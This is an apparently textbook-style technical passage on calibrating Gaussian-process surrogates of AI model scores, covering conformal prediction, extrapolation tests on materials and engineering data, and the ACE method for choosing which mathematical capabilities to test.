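The Goldstein-Price function is a polynomial in two variables whose values range from 3 to about a million over its usual square domain. Pion and Vazquez fitted a GP with a constant mean and a Matérn kernel to the function's exact values at 150 random points, then tested it at 1,500 new points drawn from the same distribution. With kernel parameters chosen by maximum likelihood, the GP's predictions were accurate but its stated probabilities were poorly calibrated.

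Their main measure of calibration uses u, the probability that the surrogate gave to values below the true one at each test point, which a calibrated surrogate spreads evenly between 0 and 1. The measure, called KS-PIT after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the probability integral transform, is the largest departure from an even spread:

KS-PIT = max over t of |(share of test points with u ≤ t) − t|

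If the errors are normal but twice as large as the surrogate's standard deviations imply, the 95% intervals cover only 67% of the true values, and KS-PIT is 0.16. KS-PIT is also 0.16 if the errors are half as large as implied, so it doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. Pion and Vazquez also report the difference between actual and nominal coverage, averaged over all nominal levels. This average cannot exceed twice the KS-PIT.

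Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions. In an example from the same paper, the true function is constant, but the surrogate's prediction varies over the whole real line as the input goes from 0 to 1. It varies in such a way that u is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the surrogate is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions are absurd. Pion and Vazquez therefore also report accuracy and a score that rewards distributions that are both narrow and correct.

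### Why intervals fail between the runs

If the unknown function were a random draw from the prior, as the GP formulas assume, the error at each new point, divided by the posterior standard deviation, would follow a standard normal distribution. But the Goldstein-Price function is fixed, as a model's true scores are, so the standardised errors across the test points can have any distribution. With 40 runs of the function, Pion and Vazquez found that this distribution was far from normal, especially in the tails. One likely reason is that the function is comparatively flat over much of the square and very steep near some edges, while a stationary kernel uses the same signal variance and length-scales everywhere.

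Fitting the signal variance to the data corrects part of the problem. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, studied how much, for exact observations and a kernel whose only fitted parameter is its scale (the signal standard deviation s). Let R be the matrix of correlations between the n runs, and take the prior mean as known. The maximum likelihood estimate of s is then

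ŝ = √((y − m₀)ᵀR⁻¹(y − m₀)/n)

Suppose the function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions smoother than typical draws from the GP. Each function in this space has a finite norm B, which is larger for rougher functions. The quadratic form under the root can never exceed B², so ŝ is at most B/√n and shrinks as the runs accumulate. The prediction error at z is at most B × u(z), where u(z) now stands for the posterior standard deviation at z under a signal variance of 1. The surrogate states a standard deviation of ŝ × u(z), so

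|error at z| / (stated standard deviation at z) ≤ B/ŝ

The right-hand side grows in proportion to √n, so the intervals can be too narrow by at most a factor of order √n. Quadrupling the number of runs at most doubles the bound. Karvonen and colleagues call such overconfidence "slow", and prove related bounds for Matérn kernels when the function is rougher than the kernel assumes.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the intervals for any particular function become too narrow. Numerical experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the true factor grows more slowly than the bound. Karvonen and colleagues also prove that for some especially smooth functions the intervals eventually become too wide.

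In *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, Wang (2020) proved a negative result for nearly the same setting. Reliable intervals would need a signal variance near B², but the fitted variance is at most B²/n. Wang showed that if the ratio of error to interval width is measured in a way that gives extra weight to large values, no fixed widening factor keeps that measure bounded for all functions with a norm of at most 1 and all numbers of runs. This result concerns the worst-case function, which can change with the number of runs, so it doesn't imply that the intervals for one particular model's scores get steadily worse.

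Evaluators normally fit the length-scale too, which neither result covers. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, analysed a fitted length-scale with a prior very close to the squared exponential. They used the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised regression in which one observes a whole curve through noise that shrinks as n grows. For functions with detail at every scale (Fourier coefficients that decline at a steady polynomial rate), the probability that the 95% region contains the true function tends to zero, even if the region is widened by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). This happens because maximum likelihood selects too long a length-scale, so the surrogate smooths away real detail and its error bars shrink faster than its errors. For much smoother functions, whose coefficients decline exponentially,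 widening the region by a large enough constant factor is sufficient.

Hadji and Szábo also simulated ordinary regression with noisy observations at random points between 0 and 1. They generated 100 datasets of each size from one function, fitted a squared exponential kernel, and counted how often the 95% interval at a given point contained the true value:

| Point | 100 observations | 500 observations | 1,000 observations |
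|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| 0.3188 (the function's peak) | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 92% | 97% |

Coverage here is the share of datasets for which the interval at one fixed point contains the true value, rather than the share of points covered in a single dataset. Coverage averaged over all points could look acceptable even if the intervals at the peak almost always missed the true value. This matters to an evaluator searching for the prompt or temperature with the highest score, because the search is meant to find the peak.

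Hadji and Szábo propose two corrections. The first multiplies every interval's width by log n, which is 4.6 for 100 observations and 6.9 for 1,000. This raised coverage to at least 96% at all three points, but made the intervals too wide to be of much use. The second, which they prefer, shortens the fitted length-scale by multiplying the kernel's scaling parameter by log n. This only about doubled the widths, but coverage at the peak was still between 35% and 55%. They also recommend considering Matérn kernels, which followed the true function better in their plots. Petit and colleagues, cited by Pion and Vazquez, found that the choice of kernel family often matters more than the criterion for fitting its parameters.

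### Split conformal prediction

Instead of deriving the width of an interval from the normal distribution, an evaluator can set it from errors on held-out runs. In split conformal prediction, the evaluator

1. divides the runs into a fitting set and a calibration set of m runs;
2. fits the GP, including all its kernel parameters, to the fitting set only;
3. computes a standardised residual for each calibration run, rᵢ = |yᵢ − m(xᵢ)| / √v(xᵢ);
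4. sorts the residuals and takes the k-th smallest as q, where k is 0.95(m + 1) rounded up to a whole number;
5. uses m(z) ± q√v(z) as the 95% interval at each new configuration z.

The GP's own interval has the same form with q fixed at 1.96, so conformal prediction leaves the predictions unchanged and multiplies all the error bars by the same factor.

A rank argument shows why the method works. If the new configuration comes from the same population as the calibration runs, its residual is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions when all the residuals are sorted together. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(m + 1), which is at least 95% by the choice of k. The errors don't have to be normal, and the kernel doesn't have to be correct. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), which applies the method to neural-network surrogates,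 adds that coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(m + 1).

A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration runs. With 19, k = 0.95 × 20 = 19, so q is the largest of the 19 residuals, and a single unusual run sets the width of every interval. If the largest residual is 2.8, a configuration with a posterior standard deviation of 4 points gets an interval of ±11.2 points instead of ±7.8. With 18 runs, k would be 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, but there is no nineteenth residual, so the interval is infinite. With 39 runs, q is the second largest residual.

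The method suits a grid of 480 configurations with a budget of 60 runs. The evaluator can choose 41 configurations in any way, fit the GP to them, and then draw 19 more at random from the remaining 439 for calibration. Each of the 439 is equally likely to be drawn, so the guarantee applies to the 420 that are left out. The calibration runs must be drawn at random because runs chosen by Bayesian optimisation cluster where the surrogate predicted high scores or large uncertainty, so their residuals may not be typical. The evaluator can still use such runs to fit the GP.

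Because the calibration runs return noisy scores, the intervals' coverage guarantee applies to the score that a similar run would measure at the new configuration. Pion and Vazquez point out that guarantees for the true function are generally unattainable without a model of the noise.

### Four repairs on six test functions

Setting runs aside for calibration leaves fewer for the fit, so several methods use every run for both purposes. The Jackknife+ leaves out one run at a time, predicts it from a fit to the others, and combines the error with that fit's prediction at the new configuration. Full conformal prediction adds each candidate score for the new configuration to the data, computes a residual for every point from all the others, and keeps the candidate unless its own residual is among the most extreme.

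Pion and Vazquez developed two further methods. CPS-GP uses the same leave-one-out residuals as full conformal prediction but keeps their signs. As the candidate score increases, its residual overtakes that of each run exactly once, and the n crossing points form the steps of a complete predictive distribution. This distribution gives intervals at any level, although their ends can be infinite when there are few runs. BCR-GP keeps the GP's predictions but replaces the normal distribution with one whose scale and tail thickness it estimates from the leave-one-out residuals. It has no guarantee without assumptions about the errors, but its distributions are smooth, which makes them easier to use in Bayesian optimisation. Smaller values of its tolerance δ make it more cautious by widening the intervals.

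A separate experiment compared the methods with 20 runs per input variable, so the Goldstein-Price function had 40 runs instead of 150. Each test used 4,000 new points and 100 repetitions. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals, with δ = 0.1 for BCR-GP.

| Function | Inputs | Unmodified GP | Jackknife+ | Full conformal | CPS-GP | BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein-Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
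| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Hartmann | 3 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Dixon-Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The unmodified GP's coverage was within about four percentage points of the target on four of the six functions. Its worst undercoverage was on Goldstein-Price, where the 90% intervals covered 85% of the true values and the 95% intervals covered 88%. With normal errors, raising coverage from 88% to 93% would require intervals about 1.17 times as wide. The Jackknife+ intervals were 1.60 times as wide, which is consistent with heavy tails. On Branin, the GP's intervals were too wide, and the Jackknife+ intervals covered 95% of the true values at 0.58 times the width.

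The KS-PIT results were similar. On Goldstein-Price, KS-PIT fell from 0.16 for the GP to 0.12 for both CPS-GP and BCR-GP, and on Branin it fell from 0.24 to 0.14 and 0.13 respectively. On Dixon-Price, the GP was slightly better than either, at 0.07 against 0.09 and 0.08. Recalibration therefore helped most where the GP was badly miscalibrated, and helped little or not at all elsewhere.

The paper's widths for its own two methods are hard to reconcile with its coverage figures. On Branin it lists BCR-GP's intervals as 1.91 times as wide as the GP's, although their coverage was lower. Both intervals have the same centre, so the wider one must contain every value that the narrower one does. A few repetitions with extreme ratios might have raised the average, but the listed widths are still a poor guide to how much wider BCR-GP's intervals typically are.

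None of these methods changes the relative sizes of the error bars much. If the error bars are too narrow for one model and too wide for another, multiplying them all by a common factor corrects the overall coverage but leaves both problems in place. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) instead computes the error bars with a second set of kernel parameters, chosen to make the intervals as narrow as possible while still covering the required share of held-out data. A different length-scale changes how quickly the error bars widen between runs, which a common factor can't do.

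On seven regression datasets, Capone and colleagues compared the second-kernel method with an earlier one by Kuleshov and colleagues, which rescales the GP's error bars to match the held-out data. The two had nearly the same calibration error, but the second kernel's 95% intervals were 1.8 to 3 times narrower. On the Boston house price dataset, their average width was 0.76, against 1.4 for rescaling and 7.4 for the unmodified GP. The unmodified GP had the widest intervals on every dataset, so miscalibration often means that the intervals are too wide.

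Capone and colleagues prove that coverage is within 1/(m + 1) of the target. However, they choose the second kernel using the same calibration data that sets the final width, so Pion and Vazquez's objection to reusing data seems to apply. The reuse had no visible effect on these datasets, but it could matter with only 19 calibration runs and several length-scales to choose.

### What the guarantee requires

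The rank argument requires the calibration runs and the new configuration to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if they swap places. Fitting the kernel to the same runs breaks this condition, because the fitted parameters then depend on every run but not on the new configuration. The residual at the new configuration therefore tends to be larger than those of the calibration runs, which helps explain why the conformal methods in the table mostly reached 93% or 94% coverage instead of 95%.

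Pion and Vazquez used the six-input Hartmann function, the hardest case for CPS-GP, to test the effect of reusing the runs to set the kernel parameters. When they took the parameters from an independent dataset, average coverage matched the target. When they reused the runs, coverage was worse with few runs, but the difference nearly vanished beyond about 120 runs. Splitting 60 runs, with half used to fit the kernel and half to predict, raised the root-mean-square error from 0.30 to 1.03. They reused the data in their main comparison and accepted the loss of the exact guarantee.

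Even when exchangeability holds, 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator could have drawn. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, emphasise that the coverage from one small set can be well below this average. In the 19-run case, coverage is below 90% whenever all 19 residuals fall within the smallest 90% of the population, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. An evaluator who uses the largest residual and wants to be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage needs 59 calibration runs, nearly the whole budget of 60, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the usual guarantee with one of this kind, which gives the probability that a particular set of intervals reaches a stated coverage.

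The 95% is also an average over configurations. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) applies conformal prediction to GP models of atomic systems. It notes that the method can't guarantee coverage at a particular input without further assumptions. The method can guarantee coverage within each of several classes if the analyst calibrates each class separately. For a grid with three AI models, calibrating each model separately takes at least 19 runs per model, or 57 in total.

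The guarantee no longer holds when the new configurations come from outside the range of the calibration runs. Suppose the calibration runs have context lengths between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens and the new configuration has 256,000. Its residual is no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking, and it could easily be the largest by a wide margin. The posterior standard deviation is already near its ceiling there, so only a larger q could widen the interval much. To cover the fall to 30% accuracy in the earlier example, q would have to exceed 11, and the calibration runs would not produce a value that large.

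### Weighting for a known shift

If the evaluator knows how the new configurations differ in distribution from the calibration runs, weights can restore the guarantee. Pion and Vazquez suggest importance weights for residuals when the runs don't follow the target distribution. The weight of a configuration x is

w(x) = (density of x among new configurations) / (density of x among calibration runs)

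In weighted conformal prediction, each calibration residual rᵢ gets a share of the total probability in proportion to its weight. The new configuration z also gets a share, but its residual is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite:

share of run i = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(z))

share at infinity = w(z) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(z))

The factor q is now the smallest residual such that runs with residuals up to q have a total share of at least 95%. Such a residual exists only if the share at infinity is at most 5%. With equal weights and 19 runs, the share at infinity is exactly 1/20, so q is the largest residual, as before.

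Suppose an evaluator has 100 calibration runs, 25 at each of four context lengths, but users will choose the longest, 64,000 tokens, 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Each run at 64,000 tokens then has a weight of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 and each of the others 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, so a residual at the longest length counts seven times as much as one at a shorter length. For a new configuration at 64,000 tokens, the share at infinity is 2.8/(100 + 2.8), or 2.7%, and the interval is finite. With only 20 calibration runs in the same proportions, the share rises to 2.8/(20 + 2.8), or 12%, and the interval is infinite. Weighting therefore needs more calibration runs than the unweighted method, even when all the new configurations lie within the tested range.

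No number of calibration runs is enough where the calibration density is zero. If some users will choose 256,000 tokens and no calibration run could have had that length, the denominator of w(z) is zero. As the density there approaches zero, w(z) grows without limit and the share at infinity approaches 100%, so no finite residual can reach a total share of 95%. For an accuracy score, the method then supports only the interval from 0% to 100%.

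A better weighting scheme could not avoid this. Two models could have identical scores at every length up to 64,000 tokens, yet score 75% and 30% at 256,000. Both would produce the same calibration data, so any method that uses only these data must give both the same interval. A shorter interval requires either runs at the new length or an assumption, such as a trend, about how scores continue beyond the tested range.

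In practice, this problem may go unnoticed. An evaluator who estimates the two densities from samples will often use a smooth curve that stays slightly above zero even at lengths with no runs. The weight at 256,000 tokens is then finite, and if the estimated density there is not too small, the software returns a finite interval whose width depends on how the curve's tail was chosen. Weighting also assumes that only the mix of configurations has changed. If a provider updates the model, the score at each configuration can change, and the old residuals then no longer describe the new errors. The weights also don't help against an attacker who picks configurations by their scores, because they adjust only for a distribution that the evaluator knows in advance.

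## Materials data: a test that holds out a whole region

The test points in the experiments on standard functions came from the same range as the fitted points, so those experiments can't show whether the intervals stay wide enough beyond that range. An evaluator can check this with existing runs by removing a whole region, fitting the surrogate to the rest, and comparing its intervals with the removed scores. Materials scientists use such tests because they often want to predict compositions unlike any they have measured.

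### Random cells and whole rows

Suppose an evaluator has run one model at every combination of six context lengths and six temperatures, and holds out 12 of the 36 configurations to check the surrogate. Each symbol in the table is one temperature; ● marks a run used in the fit and ○ marks a held-out run. The random split is one possible draw, and the block split holds out the two longest context lengths.

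| Context length | Random split | Block split |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | ● ○ ● ● ● ○ | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 16K | ● ● ● ○ ● ● | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 32K | ○ ● ● ● ○ ● | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 64K | ● ● ○ ● ● ● | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 128K | ● ○ ● ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ |
| 256K | ○ ● ● ○ ○ ● | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ |

Every held-out cell in the random split is next to at least one run in the fit, and four have runs in the fit on all four sides. Across random draws, an average of only about 2% of held-out cells have no neighbour in the fit, and the chance of holding out the whole 256K row is about 1 in 2,100. In the block split, each cell at 128K has one neighbour in the fit, and the cells at 256K have none.

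With a squared exponential kernel, a length-scale of one grid step in each direction and no noise, a held-out cell with runs on all four sides has a posterior standard deviation of at most 46% of the signal standard deviation s. In the block split, the figure is 71% at 128K and 98% at 256K. The interval at 256K therefore depends almost entirely on the prior mean and s, which a random split hardly tests. The interval of 82% to 94% at 128,000 tokens in the worked example also depended almost entirely on these two values.

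Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) point out in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that most comparisons of regression uncertainty use random splits, which make the fitted and test points exchangeable by construction. Random splits are a bigger problem when the data are clustered. According to *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of a materials company's software, scientists tend to measure many small variations around a few successful materials, so random cross-validation can overestimate how well a surrogate will do in a real search. The description suggests holding out one cluster at a time instead. An evaluation with many rewordings of a few basic prompts is clustered in the same way.

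Repeated measurements of one object also form a cluster. Lawal and colleagues calibrated conformal intervals for the remaining life of aircraft engines, using a GP's standard deviations. When they held out whole engines for calibration, the intervals covered 96% of the values for new engines. When they held out random rows instead, so the same engine could appear in both the fit and the calibration set, coverage fell to 91% and the intervals were about 30% narrower. The equivalent precaution in an AI evaluation is to hold out every run of a given model.

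### Cobalt levels 4 to 7

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested how the SPARC method for choosing laboratory experiments behaves beyond the conditions already measured. They used a published dataset on catalysts for the oxygen evolution reaction, the half of water splitting that produces oxygen. They fitted a surrogate to the 406 records with cobalt levels 1 to 3 and held out the 56 with levels 4 to 7. The split used only the inputs, so the measured activities could not influence which region they held out.

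The surrogate is a mixture of three GPs, called experts. One has a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a single length-scale for all inputs, and another has a squared exponential kernel with a separate length-scale for each input. The third has a sparse prior, which favours explanations that use few inputs. Experts that predict left-out records better in cross-validation get larger weights. With weights πᵢ that sum to 1, and with mᵢ(x) and vᵢ(x) for each expert's mean and variance, the mixture has

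mean: m(x) = Σ πᵢ mᵢ(x)

variance: v(x) = Σ πᵢ [vᵢ(x) + (mᵢ(x) − m(x))²]

The squared term adds uncertainty where the experts' predictions differ, but it doesn't remove the ceiling on the variance. Far from the data, experts with stationary kernels all return to their prior means, so if they share a prior mean, their predictions no longer differ.

The average standard deviation in the held-out region was 1.75 times the average at the fitted records. This ratio depends on how one measures uncertainty inside the fitted range. The standard deviation at a fitted record is low partly because that record's own measurement informs the prediction. If measurements were exact, this standard deviation would be zero, and the ratio would be infinite however little the uncertainty grew outside the range. Feng and colleagues therefore also computed the average at the fitted records by cross-validation,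 predicting each record from a fit that excluded it. For the cobalt split, this lowered the ratio to 1.73.

The choice of denominator mattered more for a second dataset, on catalysts for formate oxidation. The held-out region was the 92 of 306 records with the highest values of the first principal component, the combination of inputs that varies most. The ratio was 1.27 with the in-sample figure as the denominator and 1.13 with the cross-validated one, so about half of the apparent growth came from using the in-sample figure.

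Neither ratio shows whether the intervals contained the true values. To check this, Feng and colleagues tested an adjusted version of the surrogate, described in the last three columns of the table. It multiplies each standard deviation by a factor between 1 and 4 that rises with distance from the fitted records, and by a constant estimated from held-out errors inside the fitted region.

| Held-out region | Ratio, in-sample | Ratio, cross-validated | Ratio, adjusted | Coverage of 90% intervals | R² |
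|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen evolution, cobalt levels 4 to 7 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 2.90 | 100% | −7.74 |
| Formate oxidation, top 30% of component | 1.27 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 98% | 0.52 |
| Formate oxidation, top 20% of component | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 97% | 0.54 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean of the held-out values. An R² of −7.74 means the squared errors are 8.74 times as large as those from predicting the mean, so the typical error is almost three times the standard deviation of the held-out activities. The intervals still contained all 56 values, so each had to extend at least as far from the prediction as the error at that record. Their root-mean-square width was therefore at least 5.9 standard deviations. If the held-out activities were normally distributed, an interval 3.3 standard deviations wide around their mean would have covered 90% of them.

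The cobalt split had the largest growth in uncertainty, the highest coverage and by far the worst predictions. On formate oxidation, the uncertainty grew much less, yet the predictions were useful and the intervals were still somewhat too wide. Feng and colleagues conclude that a large ratio alone is not evidence of good calibration. The table also can't show whether the unadjusted surrogate would have covered the cobalt records. The adjustment multiplied the ratio by about 1.7, and we can't tell from 100% coverage how much of that widening was necessary.

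They also held out each cobalt level in turn. The 90% intervals had an average coverage of 92% over the seven levels, but this is largely a test of interpolation because five of the levels lie between others in the fit. The uncertainty ratio was 2.19 for level 1 and 1.41 for level 7, at the two ends of the range, but only 0.98 for level 2. One level contains a single record, so its coverage can only be 0% or 100%, and it may count as much in the average as a level with many records.

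### Growing uncertainty and sufficient uncertainty

A surrogate's uncertainty can grow outside the data but by less than its errors. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) described this problem in a tutorial for engineers, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*. They fitted a GP to eight noisy points on the curve sin(0.9x), in two groups between x = −3 and x = 4. On test points from −5 to 5, the 90% intervals covered 95% of the values. When they extended the test range to −15 to 15, the surrogate became overconfident. Its intervals had stopped widening by about x = −6 and x = 7, and they explain that the error may continue to grow beyond those points.

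But in their example, the error can't grow for long because a sine stays between −1 and 1. Some of the overconfidence probably comes from the curve's shape instead. A sine has a standard deviation of 0.71, but many of its values are near its extremes. Suppose the prediction has returned to zero and the surrogate has exactly the right standard deviation. The 50% interval then runs from −0.48 to 0.48 and contains only 32% of the sine's values, while the 95% interval contains all of them.

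A curve that keeps rising is a clearer test. *TabPFN* (2025), which compares a neural network for tabular data with GP regression, fitted GPs to noisy points between −1 and 1 on several curves, including the parabola x². It then tested them from −4.5 to 4.5. Outside the fitted range, the GP's predictions for the parabola soon returned to the prior mean of zero. The parabola itself rises to about 20 at the ends of the test range, so the error kept growing.

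Uncertainty estimates can rank errors well and still be too small. Lawal and colleagues tested ensembles of five neural networks outside their fitted range. The median correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, but the 95% intervals covered only 60% of the values. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces on atoms, likewise notes that uncertainties can rank errors better and still be too narrow where the model extrapolates.

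A good ranking may be enough for choosing the next run. Feng and colleagues used the predictions and uncertainties of their three-expert surrogate to decide which of the 56 held-out catalysts to measure first. The first batch of 14 included six of the 14 most active catalysts, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. This result is encouraging but could easily be luck. An evaluator who reports an interval instead of choosing a run also needs the interval's width to be right.

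### Coverage in other held-out regions

Lawal and colleagues measured how coverage changes as test points move away from the data. They used seven engineering datasets and three kinds of test:

- In the first, the test points came from the same range as the fitted ones, and the GP's 95% intervals covered an average of 93%.
- In the second, the two ranges overlapped but the test points were concentrated towards one end, and coverage fell to 87%.
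- In the third, five datasets had test points entirely beyond the fitted range, such as concrete older than any specimen in the fit, and the other two had a new type of engine fault or a new season. Coverage fell to 70%.

Conformal calibration, which brought coverage to 96% in the first test, reached only 75% in the third.

The 70% average combines very different failures. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a GP with a squared exponential kernel covered every value beyond the fitted range, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the range of the quantity it was predicting. The same kernel covered 8% of values when predicting the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the fit. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by validation inside the fitted range, mostly selecting Matérn kernels, coverage fell to 80% on the turbine data and rose to 48% on the buildings.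 Across eight tuned methods, the improvement from tuning inside the range had a correlation of only 0.04 with the improvement beyond it, so validation on nearby data gave almost no guidance about which settings to use for extrapolation.

The buildings show the return to the prior mean in real data. Heating needs rise with the area of glass, from about 22.8 kWh per square metre at the largest area in the fit to 25.4 at the held-out area. The GP predicted a fall to 21.9. Its intervals widened there, but not enough to cover most of the held-out values.

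In another test, Lawal and colleagues fitted the surrogate to readings from a cheap air-quality sensor up to the end of November and tested it on the following winter. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, yet monthly coverage from December to March was between 69% and 74%. The relation between the sensor's signals and the pollution had changed with the season and the sensor's age, and neither was an input. A posterior standard deviation that depends on distance between inputs can't reflect such a change.

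Some studies find the opposite error, with intervals that are too wide. *Path-length dependence of parton energy loss across collision systems* (2026) fitted a GP to a measure of how strongly collisions between nuclei suppress fast particles, leaving out one of four types of nucleus at a time. The GP's 68% intervals covered 97% of the held-out values, so if the errors were normal, the stated standard deviations were more than twice as large as they should have been. A method based on boosted decision trees was about as accurate, but none of the held-out values fell inside its 68% intervals. The result favours GPs, but only the tests on oxygen and lead required extrapolation in size, because the other two nuclei, neon and xenon, lie between them.

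Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Mean-Field*, compared predicted variances with squared errors. They ordered each dataset along a random direction, fitted the surrogate to one half and tested it on the other. One surrogate was a sparse GP, an approximation that summarises the data with a small set of points. On the dataset they examined most closely, its variance matched its mean squared error even as both grew, but its predictions were rather inaccurate, so its intervals were wide. A more flexible model with several layers of GPs gave smaller variances, but with a common approximation its squared errors grew larger than those variances.

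These results are compatible because the outcome depends on whether the kernel and prior happen to suit the held-out region. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, reaches a similar view from a one-dimensional example in which a GP and three other methods had nearly the right coverage inside the fitted range but lost it when the test included points outside that range. It adds that GPs with carefully chosen kernels can do better than other methods in mild extrapolation.

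Block tests also suit the scores of machine-learning systems. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) describes such a test for a GP that predicts the measured advantage of quantum models across 8,100 experimental cells on 27 datasets. The test holds out all the cells from one dataset at a time and compares predicted with actual coverage. If the cells are spread evenly across the datasets, a random split would let the surrogate train on hundreds of results from the same dataset as each held-out cell. The relevant sample size for judging predictions on a new dataset is the number of datasets, 27.

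A block test can show that intervals are too narrow without showing how much wider they need to be further out. For example, given only Claude's LOCA-bench scores at 8K, 16K and 32K tokens, the constant-mean surrogate used earlier for these scores predicts 86.7% at 64K, with a 95% interval from 75% to 98%. The measured score was 65.3%, so the interval would have to be 1.9 times as wide to include it. Widening the interval at 128K by the same factor would put its lower end at 62%, still far above the measured 34.0%.

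## ACE: predicting mathematical capabilities from text embeddings

The earlier surrogates had mostly numeric inputs, such as context length or cobalt level, so the distance between two configurations was easy to compute. Prompts and skills have no natural coordinates. If each skill had its own 0-or-1 input, a run on factoring polynomials would be as informative about Markov chains as about solving equations.

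A text encoder is a neural network that turns each skill's description into coordinates, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A GP that measures distance between embeddings then assumes that a model gets similar scores on skills with similar descriptions. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold, because the encoder learned from text and not from any model's scores (ProEval, covered in the next section, tunes its embeddings on past evaluations). The textbook section *Gaussian Processes on latent representations* also cautions that Euclidean distance, which stationary kernels use, may not be the best measure of similarity.

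### From 78 descriptions to points on a map

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, May 2025), a paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, applied this idea to mathematics. Its method, ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation), uses one language model, the scientist, to write tests for evaluating another, the subject.

The scientist model was OpenAI's o4-mini. It divided mathematics into ten areas, such as algebra and calculus, and the areas into 78 capabilities, such as polynomial factorization. It then wrote problems for each capability, solved them, and checked its solutions in a separate pass. This produced 8,529 tasks, between 80 and 120 per capability. The researchers solved 180 tasks by hand to test the model's checking. Of its solutions to these tasks, the model had accepted 159, one of which was wrong, and had rejected 14 correct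 ones.

A subject's score on a capability is the share of its tasks that it answers correctly. Capabilities have 109 tasks on average, and with that many, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This may understate the noise, because the researchers found that many tasks within a capability resembled each other.

ACE joins each capability's name, area and description into one text and uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to convert it into 512 numbers. Fitting a GP in 512 dimensions is difficult with so few scores, so ACE reduces each embedding to two coordinates. The researchers tried both principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE for this, and used the t-SNE coordinates in the main experiment.

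ACE builds on the method in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), published three months earlier. There too, a scientist model invented tasks for a subject model. Lu, Hu and Clune used the same encoder as ACE to find the existing tasks nearest to each new proposal, so that the scientist could discard near-duplicates. They used t-SNE only to plot the 1,330 tasks that remained, whereas ACE uses t-SNE coordinates as the inputs of a GP.

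### Two rules for choosing the next capability

ACE starts by testing the subject on two randomly chosen capabilities. It then repeats four steps:

1. fit the GP to the scores so far;
2. compute the posterior variance at every untested capability;
3. use a selection rule to choose one of them;
4. test the subject on it and add the score to the data.

The researchers compared two selection rules. The first, from David MacKay, chooses the capability with the largest posterior variance:

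next = the x that maximises v(x)

The second, from David Cohn, chooses the capability whose test should lower the total variance most. ACE approximates this with the average variance over the untested capabilities:

next = the x that minimises the average of v(z | runs so far and x) over untested z

The evaluator can compute this before running the test, because the posterior variance does not depend on the scores when the kernel is fixed. If C(z, x) is the posterior covariance between the true scores at z and x, and τ² is the noise variance, then testing x lowers the variance at z by

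C(z, x)² / (v(x) + τ²)

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose five capabilities remain untested, four in a tight cluster and one far from everything else. The signal standard deviation is 15 points and the noise standard deviation is 4. Any two capabilities in the cluster have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with a single capability the evaluator has already tested. The posterior standard deviation is then 13.8 points in the cluster and 15 at the isolated capability. Under MacKay's rule, the evaluator tests the isolated capability next, which leaves the other four at 13.8. Under Cohn's rule, the evaluator tests one from the cluster, which lowers the other three to 9.4 and leaves the isolated one at 15. The average variance of the four still untested is 191 squared points under MacKay's rule and 122 under Cohn's.

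Cohn's rule therefore favours capabilities with many close neighbours on the map. If the map puts unrelated capabilities close together, the rule overestimates how much testing one of them reduces uncertainty about the others.

### Results for o3-mini

Afkanpour and colleagues first tried both rules on an artificial curve, sin(20πx) exp(−5x), with 32 noisy points to choose from. Over 200 repetitions, Cohn's rule reduced both the prediction error and the posterior standard deviation faster than MacKay's.

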